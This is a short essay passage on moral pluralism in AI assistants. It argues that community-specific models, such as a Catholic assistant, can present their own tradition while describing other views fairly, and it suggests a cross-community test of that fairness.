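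Moral arguments leave more room for difference. A shared model does not guarantee common ground either, because it may give everyone the same bland summary or one company's opinions. A Catholic assistant can present Catholic teaching as its users expect and still describe a Muslim or secular view accurately when someone asks. Developers could test this by asking members of each community how fairly other communities' models describe their views.
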